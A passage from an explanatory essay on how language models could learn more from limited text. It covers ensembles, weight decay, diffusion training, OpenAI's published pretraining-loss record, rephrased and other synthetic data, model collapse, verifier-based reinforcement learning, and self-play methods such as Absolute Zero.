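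They obtained an even larger saving in data when they took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens, with several passes over them, beat the usual method applied to all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving. This is closer to an adult learning a new subject. However, the usual method ran with the dataset makers' settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

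The 5.17-fold saving comes from a tiny corpus by current standards. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the saving will persist with more data, but 20 trillion tokens are 100,000 times as many as they started with. Training an ensemble of oversized models at that scale would also take an enormous amount of compute.

### Hiding words and filling them in

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues found a way to get slightly more out of the same text. Their method shows a model each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens blanked out, and trains it to predict the next token both times. The blanks make it harder for the model to rely on memorised phrases. The method lowered the loss for every model they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and helped the larger ones most. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They calculate that adding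 the method to strong weight decay is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

The idea comes from diffusion language models. Training hides a random share of a passage, from almost nothing to all of it, and the model fills in the blanks using the words on both sides. The blanks fall in different places each time, so one passage provides many different training examples. Two groups reported in 2025 that diffusion models beat ordinary left-to-right models when both trained repeatedly on the same limited corpus, which suggested that diffusion models were better at learning from scarce text.

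Xu and colleagues found that most of that advantage disappeared when both kinds of model were trained with strong weight decay. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion model's true loss may be slightly lower than the measured one, so the two were about equal, and the results were similar at two other sizes. The advantage in the earlier studies came mostly from poor regularisation of the ordinary models, whose training did too little to discourage memorising.

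Diffusion models also take more compute to train. A widely quoted estimate is that they need 16 times as much as an ordinary autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* by training about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters. They got a ratio of 17.8 with the older scoring method, which assumes that a diffusion model fills in the blanks in a random order. In practice, the model starts with the token it is most confident about, and scoring the same models in that order reduced the ratio to 12.8.

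Design changes further reduced the compute that diffusion models need. A more efficient network that fills in text in blocks of 32 tokens needed 7.8 times the compute of an ordinary next-token model, and blocks of four needed 3.0 times. The compute falls partly because smaller blocks make the diffusion model more like a next-token model; a block of one token would amount to predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues measured compute rather than data, and whether models with small blocks learn any more from repeated text is still open.

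| Method | Data saving | Scale of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters, starting from a balanced model | 7 to 9 times | Extrapolated from models with up to 16 billion parameters |
| Four epochs instead of one (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Almost 4 times | Up to 9 billion parameters |
| Strong weight decay, larger models and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 5.17 times | 200 million tokens, up to 1.4 billion parameters per model |
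| Repetition and ensembles in further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 17.5 times | 4 billion tokens, compared with 73 billion |
| Blanking out part of the input (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | 200 to 400 million tokens, up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Diffusion instead of next-token prediction (Xu and colleagues) | Little or none after strong weight decay | 100 million tokens, up to 664 million parameters |

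Nobody has tested all of these together, and their benefits surely overlap. Even if the general-purpose savings multiplied in full (8.5 for size, 4 for repetition, 5.17 for Kim and colleagues' method and 1.3 for the blanks), the combined factor would be about 230, and a model that now needs 20 trillion tokens would still need more than 300 times as many words as an adult. For a heavily overtrained model, where size alone might save a factor of 150 to 300, the same calculation would leave a factor of only 10 to 20. So Patel is probably right that size can't close the gap, but present methods together might close most of it, at least for language and with a very large amount of compute.

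Developers can also have a model write new documents from the ones they already have. Some founders have started companies specifically to improve data efficiency.

The industry's progress has come more from choosing better text than from learning more from the same text. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of published methods and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer corpora reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while newer models and training methods reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. These figures measure savings in compute, not how much data a model needs.

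Better selection also doesn't enlarge the stock of text. A developer who keeps only the best pages has to train on them dozens of times, and according to Patel and Han, this works less well for a large model than training on a bigger corpus of lower average quality.

### What OpenAI's loss record says about data

If text were running out and training methods weren't improving, the loss of new models should have stopped falling. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders a way to check this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, and he released OpenAI's own figures.

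The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Each was measured before reinforcement learning, using the same unseen code from the company's own codebase. The post calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the Chinchilla formula.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). These scores mean that the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 48 percent for the unreleased model.

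Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and that the big drop began with GPT-5.3.

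The drop shows that pretraining hadn't reached its end. The flat years look like what Sutskever and Musk described, but they may have had little to do with data. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. On this account, the drop mostly reflects OpenAI catching up.

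The record doesn't show whether the models became more data-efficient, because it plots loss against dates and omits the number of parameters, the number of distinct tokens and how many times each model was trained on them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute, but that wouldn't distinguish a model that learned more from the same text from one trained on more text. Since the test consists of code, a developer could also lower the loss by putting more code into the training data.

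The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The set of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and notes that the curve doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a company can make a model considerably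 more capable without getting any more out of its stock of text.

The speed of the drop still narrows the possible explanations. In the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants, each doubling of the data removes only about 22 percent of the loss that comes from limited data, so steady growth should bring smaller and smaller improvements. A sevenfold acceleration requires a sudden jump in scale, a better choice of data, or a training method with different constants. Only the last would mean that OpenAI's models had moved to a different curve of the kind Patel thinks humans are on, and OpenAI hasn't published the token counts needed to tell whether they have.

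## What text written by models can and cannot add

Ensembles and stronger regularisation extract more from text that people have already written. A developer can also have a model write as much new text as the available computing power allows. How much another model can learn from that text depends largely on the source of its information.

### Where the information comes from

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, as in the earlier example of turning an encyclopedia article on tides into a conversation. The facts come from the article, while the model supplies the wording and order and sometimes introduces mistakes.

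In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The facts in that output come from what the teacher learned, often from a far larger corpus than the student's. Distillation helps a company that is behind, but the company with the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

A model can also write without a source document. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style lessons written this way, and Musk's self-graded essay would be another example. The facts in such text come from the parameters of the model that wrote it, and so from that model's training data.

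Most experiments mix rewording the source text with adding information from the model that rewrites it. If a large model rewrites a forum post about tides to train a small model, it may add from its own training that the Sun's gravity also affects tides. The small model then learns something that wasn't in the post.

### The objection from information theory

A theorem seems to rule out any gain when a model trains on its own output. Let W be the facts about the world that we care about, X the model's training data, and Y the text it generates. The mutual information I(W;X) is how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about W, in bits. If Y depends on W only through X, the data-processing inequality holds:

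I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

The proof is short. We can split what X and Y together tell us about W in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X. It is zero because the model generated Y using only X and random numbers unrelated to W. The last term can't be negative, so I(W;Y) is at most I(W;X).

Suppose no document in the training corpus gives the depth of a certain lake or enough information to work it out. A model trained on that corpus can write ten thousand articles that each state a depth, but it will be guessing from what it knows about other lakes. If the developer lets the model search the web, or uses a verifier to discard wrong answers, the search results or the verifier can add information that the corpus lacks.

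The theorem settles the case of the lake, but under it, anything that follows from the data counts as information the learner already has. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so by this measure the equation "8,633 = 89 × 97" adds nothing to the number alone. Most readers would still learn something from the equation. A model with limited computation can likewise learn from text that spells out consequences of its training data, because it has not worked them all out itself.

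### A measure for learners with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this reply into a formal theory. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess without using human games. The rules of chess and the training procedure fit into a short program. By classical measures, everything AlphaZero learned about openings and tactics therefore contains hardly any more information than that program, even though storing it takes megabytes of parameters.

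Suppose you want to send someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual one, which takes about log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P* that minimises the expected total:

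|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much pattern a learner can find in the allowed time, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just assigns equal odds to heads and tails. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

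Computation can create information for an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Someone with unlimited time could work out the seed, but for everyone else nearly every bit is new. This information is useless, though, because it contains no pattern they could learn.

Finzi and colleagues generated patterns with cellular automata, using a row of 64 cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. They compared three rules whose programs are all tiny and take the same time to run. Under rule 15, the model soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it improved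 slowly throughout training, and this data had by far the highest epiplexity.

A developer who wants useful synthetic data should therefore avoid transformations that are easy to undo, such as swapping words for synonyms. The order of the material can also matter. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of each chess game before its moves, models predicted the games less well than when the moves came first, but learned more structure because they had to infer how the position could have arisen.

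The theory explains how synthetic text could help without violating the data-processing inequality, but it doesn't show that any particular text will help. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure in the data is relevant to a given task. For example, a model that has learned to predict the cellular automaton rule 54 may be no better at contract law.

### How much rephrasing helps

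In the largest controlled comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The same model also wrote textbook chapters from keywords or outlines, using what it had learned in training.

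With a large training budget, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. Textbook chapters alone did clearly worse than web text, but a mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedia-style text was consistently around 30 percent.

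Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, so some of the speed-up may come from tidying text that most developers would have thrown away. They also had plenty of fresh web text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that text runs out.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested that case with the 200 million tokens of web text used in their ensemble experiments. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote each of 164,000 documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of real and rephrased text and measured its loss on real text only. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as they would expect from 1.48 times as much real text. More rephrasing would probably not have helped much.

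The rephrased documents average 708 tokens each and total about 3.7 billion tokens, more than 18 times the original corpus. They produced the same gain as 96 million new real tokens, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to match one new real token.

Kim and colleagues increased the saving with the same 32 generations by building very long documents. It rose to 1.64 times when they joined all the rephrasings of a document, with the original at the end, and to 1.80 times when they split each document into pieces and had the Llama model write a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. They suspect the reason is one given by Finzi and colleagues, that recovering a detailed text from a vaguer version is harder than the reverse.

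The gains from synthetic text could come from distillation. The Llama model that generated the text was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student, and could have passed on some of what it had learned. Kim and colleagues reply that a student five times larger gained more from the same synthetic text, although it had less to learn from the teacher. They also cite an experiment in which the same Llama model improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. Kang and colleagues provide some indirect support. If the benefit came mainly from leaked knowledge, a larger generator should produce more useful text, but they found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for pretraining than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and was worse when written in encyclopedia style.

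The teacher may still have contributed, and Kim and colleagues worry more about the explanations than about the rephrasings. A cleaner test is to have a model write text without outside help. In their earlier work on ensembles, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and used that text to train another model of the same design. The loss fell, although they had added no new data.

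This benefit seems limited. When Kim and colleagues averaged many models trained this way, the predicted limit was 3.32, compared with 3.31 for an ordinary ensemble. The self-written text had apparently given a single model some of the benefit of averaging several. Rephrasings by the Llama model lowered the limit for ensembles by at least 0.12. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that rephrasing does something different, but outside knowledge would also lower the limit.

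*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports larger gains. In its experiments, text generated from a limited corpus was worth 3.7 times as many tokens as simply repeating the corpus for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 3.4 times as many for one with 2 billion. Both models also scored better on average than models trained entirely on unique human text. Making up for missing data can't explain why they beat those models, so the generated text was probably also easier to learn from, or closer to what the benchmarks test.

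Researchers disagree about whether larger models benefit more from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of it less well, while Kim and colleagues found that the larger student model gained more. The results probably differ because the synthetic text replaced fresh web pages in the first study and pages the model had already seen many times in the second.

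### Learning how documents relate

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. A model may read a paper describing a new kind of network and, much later, the code that implements it, but nothing in the training objective asks it to connect them. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, generate text that makes such connections explicit. Their procedure has four steps:

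1. They pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters on a limited corpus of 10 billion tokens, repeated many times.
2. They look for pairs of related documents in that corpus. A small separate model turns every document into a list of 1,024 numbers, and documents with similar lists count as related. They drop any pair that shares a run of 13 tokens, to avoid near-copies.
3. They train the pretrained model further to write the second document of a pair when given the first. The result is a synthesizer. One document may have several partners, so the synthesizer learns to write many different continuations.
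4. They pick documents from the corpus at random, have the synthesizer write a related one for each, and train a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

At the smaller scale, the new model trained on 200 billion tokens, made up of 75 billion synthetic tokens used once and 10 billion real tokens repeated 12.5 times. Yang and colleagues compared it with a model that saw the same real tokens 20 times and one that saw 200 billion distinct real tokens. Training each model took the same amount of computation. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

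| Model size and training length | Real text repeated | Real and synthetic text | Far more real text | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 42 percent |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 48 percent |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 58 percent |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as up to 60 percent of the improvement available from 20 times more unique data. The 60 percent figure comes from the 6-billion-parameter model, for which the whole available improvement was only 2.3 points. They also ran out of unique text at that scale, so they trained the comparison model roughly twice on 482 billion different tokens, about ten times the 50 billion in the limited corpus. Training twice on the same text is almost as good as training on fresh text. The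 method recovered less than a third of the gain in predicting held-out web text for the larger model and about a sixth for the smaller one.

The synthetic documents are unreliable sources. In one of the real documents, a reviewer of San Diego coffeehouses complains that the staff at Café Lestat can't make a good espresso. A synthetic document based on that review calls the same staff amazing. An automated check found factual errors in 15 percent of the synthetic documents from the smallest run, 6.5 percent of those from the largest, and 1.8 percent of real documents.

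Yet training on them helped. The explanation Yang and colleagues offer is that two related documents share an underlying concept c, such as coffee in San Diego. To write the second document d₂ from the first one d₁, a model has to infer the concept and then write something new about it:

P(d₂|d₁) = Σ P(d₂|c) × P(c|d₁), summed over possible concepts

Ordinary pretraining only requires a model to learn P(d), the probability of each document by itself. The synthetic corpus therefore passes on the skill of recognising what a text is about and what else people write about that subject, even where it gets facts about coffee wrong. The information was already in the real corpus, apart from whatever the small separate model contributed to the pairing.

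### Training first on patterns with no human content

Some synthetic data contains no facts about the world. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on 164 million tokens of moving patterns before showing them any text. This lowered the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by up to 6 percent and made them learn up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good human text.

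The patterns come from a grid in which each cell holds one of a few symbols. At each step, a small neural network with random parameters sets every cell's next symbol from its neighbourhood. Some grids freeze, while others develop more complex patterns. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary file-compression program to estimate how complex each run was and kept only the runs in the highest band of complexity. They cut the grids into small patches and fed the patches to the model as a sequence of tokens.

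Each sequence follows a different rule, so memorising rules doesn't help much. To predict the next grid, the model has to work out the current rule from the grids before it, which is a form of in-context learning. Researchers hope this gives the model a useful prior for language, much as the fetal mouse's retina may prepare its brain for moving scenes before there is anything to see.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) that much of the benefit depended on the size of the random values assigned to each token at the start of training. They reproduced an improvement of 5.4 percent with the original set-up, then made those initial values much smaller. Both kinds of model improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, and the gap closed.

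They also compared training on patterns with spending the same computation on text. Text always did at least as well, even when they had only 100 million tokens of it and had to repeat them. Models forgot most of what they had learned from the patterns once training moved on to language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' language.

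One benefit remained when Stern and colleagues used extra computation to train on the patterns instead of taking it from text. The patterns still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. This makes the method irrelevant to a company with trillions of tokens. The result is more relevant to the comparison with children, who hear about as much language as the models it helped, because it shows that a learner can acquire a little of what it needs for language from data that contains no language.

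### Model collapse

A model trained on another model's flawed output will add errors of its own. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known with a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new corpus, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

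For example, suppose people's heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. A researcher measures 100 people and fits a normal distribution to their heights. The researcher then discards the measurements, draws 100 new heights from the fitted distribution, fits another distribution to those, and keeps repeating the process.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so for n people the variance comes out too small, on average by a factor of (1 − 1/n). After 100 rounds with n = 100, the expected variance is

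100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37

If the mean were still 170 cm, a curve with that variance would produce a height above 190 cm about once in 2,000 draws, compared with once in 44 originally. But the mean also drifts. After 100 rounds its expected squared error is 63, equal to the fall in variance, so it is typically off by about 8 cm.

Even the 37 percent average overstates what a typical run keeps, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent of the original variance. Dividing by n − 1, the usual correction, holds the average at 100 percent, but a typical run still shrinks to about 36 percent.

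With a million people per round, 100 rounds would remove only a hundredth of a percent of the variance. Web-sized corpora should therefore preserve anything common, but they can lose rare facts. If a fact appears in three documents of a huge corpus, and a model reproduces every frequency perfectly, a new corpus of the same size will contain the fact three times on average. But it has a 5 percent chance of not containing the fact at all, and then no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 60 percent.

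All this assumes that each round's data replace the previous round's. Suppose instead that we keep the real measurements and every later batch. To keep the sums simple, hold the spread at 10 cm and look only at the mean. Each batch of n draws misses the current mean by a random error with variance 100/n. But the second batch makes up only half of the data, so it shifts the fitted mean by half of its error, the third batch shifts it by a third, and so on. The expected squared error is then

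(100/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 100 people per batch, the typical error from the real measurements alone is 1 cm, and it stays below 1.3 cm no matter how many rounds follow. If each batch replaced the last, the error would reach 10 cm after 100 rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved the same bound for linear regression and found that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in small language models.

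Even in this version, the synthetic heights can only make the estimate worse by adding noise, because the mean of the real sample already contains all the information that sample has about the true mean. This is the data-processing inequality applied to a learner that has extracted everything it can from its data. Language models are far from that point, so the same mathematics is a poor guide to whether synthetic text will help them.

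Some theorists have been much more pessimistic. Kang and colleagues describe work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) in which as little as 1 percent synthetic data caused collapse in a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues saw no such collapse with rephrased web pages, and they project from their fitted curves that a mixture with one third encyclopedia-style text would eventually reach the lowest loss of all. The textbook chapters did show some of the predicted damage. This difference is consistent with where the information comes from, since a rephrased page is based on a real one, while a textbook chapter relies on what the generator retained from its training. However, Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so they can't rule out slow damage over several rounds.

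The main precaution is therefore to keep the original text in the training data. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite human knowledge and then retrain on the result would be risky unless xAI also trained on the old corpus. Otherwise Grok's deletions would be permanent, including any true statements wrongly removed as errors.

### What this implies for the stopgap claim

These results give LeCun's side a better argument than model collapse does. Yang and colleagues write that their method can help only because of the transformer's "poor inductive bias", meaning its built-in assumptions don't suit what it has to learn. A transformer trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that needs "B is A", so developers also write out the reverse. A network that made such connections by itself would gain less from the synthetic documents, and perhaps nothing. The first half of the stopgap claim, that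 the extra data compensate for a weakness in how models learn, therefore looks right for rephrasing and for documents that link other documents.

The claim's further prediction that better methods will replace the present ones doesn't follow. Yang and colleagues defend the transformer because it runs well on parallel hardware, and they see synthetic text as a way to keep that advantage while fixing the weakness. Developers may keep generating text indefinitely if it stays cheaper than redesigning the network.

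Some synthetic text would be useful even to a model that learned efficiently from its data. Any learner with limited time has to work out consequences that its data leave implicit, and benefits from saving the results. A mathematics student who has read the axioms still needs to do the exercises. Similarly, a better architecture might make it pointless to train on 32 rephrasings of the same web page, but a model with that architecture would still have to work out the factors of 8,633 the first time.

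In most controlled experiments so far, generated text has had between 1.5 and 4 times the value of the real text it came from, but a large model learns from about 75,000 times as many words as an adult has. At that rate, text written by models can ease a shortage, but it can't give a model anything like a person's data efficiency. Models also can't supply facts that their inputs leave open, such as the depth of the lake, which somebody or something has to measure.

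## Data made by trial, checking and simulation

Suppose the depth of that lake is a whole number of metres from 1 to 100, and a model rates each depth as equally likely. It writes a hundred articles, one for each depth. A surveyor then measures the lake and throws away the 99 that are wrong. The remaining article contains a fact that was not in the model's training data. The surveyor's measurement supplied 6.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100).

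The best argument for synthetic data is that a verifier can check it. Text that has passed a check depends on more than the model's training data, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit it to the information in that data. In programming and mathematics, the problem already determines the answer, so a check mainly saves time. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,633. Wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one, a developer can collect correct answers to problems that the model usually gets wrong.

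### From attempts to training data

Reinforcement learning with a verifier runs in rounds. The model attempts a task many times, picking each token partly at random so that the attempts differ. The verifier checks each attempt, and training on the successes produces an improved model for the next round.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* calls this a kind of synthetic data generation. The developer uses computing power to find good attempts, then trains the model to predict them, much as it learned to predict web text.

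Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 64, the chance of at least one correct solution is 47 percent, so the developer gets correct solutions to about 470 of 1,000 such problems. If training on those solutions raises p to 0.05, the developer gets solutions to 96 percent of the problems in the next round. But with p = 0.0001, 64 attempts per problem produce solutions to only about six of the 1,000.

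The rest of those attempts are wasted. A widely used procedure called GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones and less likely to produce attempts like the worse ones. If all 64 fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them.

A verifier's mistakes also do much more harm when the success rate is low. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred. At p = 0.01, 10,000 attempts contain 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 99 of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted data is then wrong. At p = 0.0001, the verifier accepts about 100 wrong answers for every right one, and the model mostly learns to produce wrong answers that pass the check. Musk's self-graded essays have this problem, because a model judging its own work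 probably makes mistakes more often than once in a hundred.

### How much one result can teach

A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, so on average it carries at most one bit. The exact amount depends on how predictable the result was:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Average attempts per success | Average bits per result |
|---|---|---|---|
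| 0.5 | Almost 100 percent | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 percent | 10 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 47 percent | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6 percent | 10,000 | 0.0015 |

A single success at p = 0.01 carries 6.6 bits, as much as the depth of the lake, but it comes with about 99 failures that carry almost no information. All 64 results together carry about 5 bits. If each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, the model writes 320,000 tokens to get them. At the earlier estimate of about 4 bits per token of text, two tokens of a written solution contain more. Most of the information in text concerns wording rather than method, so the real gap is smaller, but it still explains why learning by trial and checking needs so many attempts.

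More detailed feedback helps a lot. Finding the depth takes about 50 guesses on average if the surveyor answers only "right" or "wrong", but at most seven if the surveyor says "deeper" or "shallower". A suite of 20 tests with separately reported results can provide up to 20 bits, and an error message can identify the line that failed. A human teacher who explains a mistake provides far more than one bit, which may partly explain why a student needs to try an exercise only once or twice.

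### Why developers still pay experts

The formula also explains why the industry buys huge numbers of demonstrations from people even though it can generate unlimited attempts by machine. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a model must already have some chance of finding the right solution, and expert demonstrations provide that chance. If demonstrations raise p from 0.0001 to 0.01, the model needs 100 attempts per success instead of 10,000. At ten cents an attempt, the cost of each success falls from $1,000 to $10. Companies that sell these demonstrations and training environments already earn billions of dollars a year.

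Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives examples of what developers buy. In an effort called Project Mercury, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI and similar companies have replaced much of their crowdsourced work with work by credentialed specialists. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into training environments, each with a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result.

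A model trained on demonstrations can get only about as good as the people who give them. Forethought calls this rough level the "human-quality ceiling", meaning the best data one can easily get from experts or from things they have built. Filtering web text and hiring better experts both move data towards this ceiling, but not above it. Checking a model's own attempts can produce data above it, because an expert can set and mark a problem without being able to solve it well. Forethought expects progress to continue above the ceiling but become harder, because developers would have to construct better data instead of extracting it from people.

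Data efficiency depends more on how far a skill learned in one environment carries over to others. Forethought thinks that generalisation from reinforcement learning is still fairly limited, and that automating AI research may require separate data for most parts of the job. If so, the amount of data needed grows with the number of skills.

### Self-play and problems that models set themselves

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so nobody has to supply opponents or examples. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by imitating human games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

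Games avoid most of the problems above. The rules are a perfect verifier, and because the opponent improves along with the player, p stays near one half, where a win or a loss is most informative. AlphaZero also learns from each move. Before moving, it searches through continuations, and training adjusts the network's initial prediction towards the move that the search ranked highest. A game of 80 moves therefore provides 80 small corrections as well as one result. The success of self-play in chess is little evidence of how well it would work on tasks that have no equal opponent and no easy way of looking ahead.

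For harder games, DeepMind went back to human examples. AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, imitated human players before playing against itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes the same order of training for robots. The company Skild AI first trained its model on drills based on human movement, then on more than 140 years of simulated self-play, and then had it play soccer in the real world.

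*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to programming by having one language model both set problems and solve them. Each problem concerns a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. For example, if the program reverses a list and then drops the first item, the model might be given the input [3, 5, 8] and have to work out the output, [5, 3]. In other problems, it has to find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check each answer, so the model can't reward itself for a wrong one.

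The difficult part is getting the model to set useful problems. Zhao and colleagues have it attempt each proposed problem n times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposal earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeeded. This seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but those usually produce no success at all. The average reward for a problem with success rate p works out as

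(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26, and with 64, about 0.06. The model therefore does best by setting problems it can solve some of the time, and these get harder as it improves.

After Absolute Zero's training, two models with 7 billion parameters scored 10.9 and 15.2 points higher on mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Other models trained by reinforcement learning on code written or chosen by experts gained an average of 0.65 points. Absolute Zero's best model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and programming combined than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

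The "zero data" in the paper's title applies only to this last stage. The models had already had ordinary pretraining on a huge amount of text and code, which gave them their initial p. The model pretrained more heavily on code started 3.6 points behind the other in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Self-play seems to have helped the models make much better use of what they had learned in pretraining.

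Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The gain rose by about 3.7 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 3.0 between the last two, but three models are too few to establish a slowdown. R-Zero, a 2025 successor that let a model set mathematics problems without an outside verifier, gives a better reason to expect a limit. It treated the model's most frequent answer as correct, and these answers became less accurate as the problems got harder over successive rounds.

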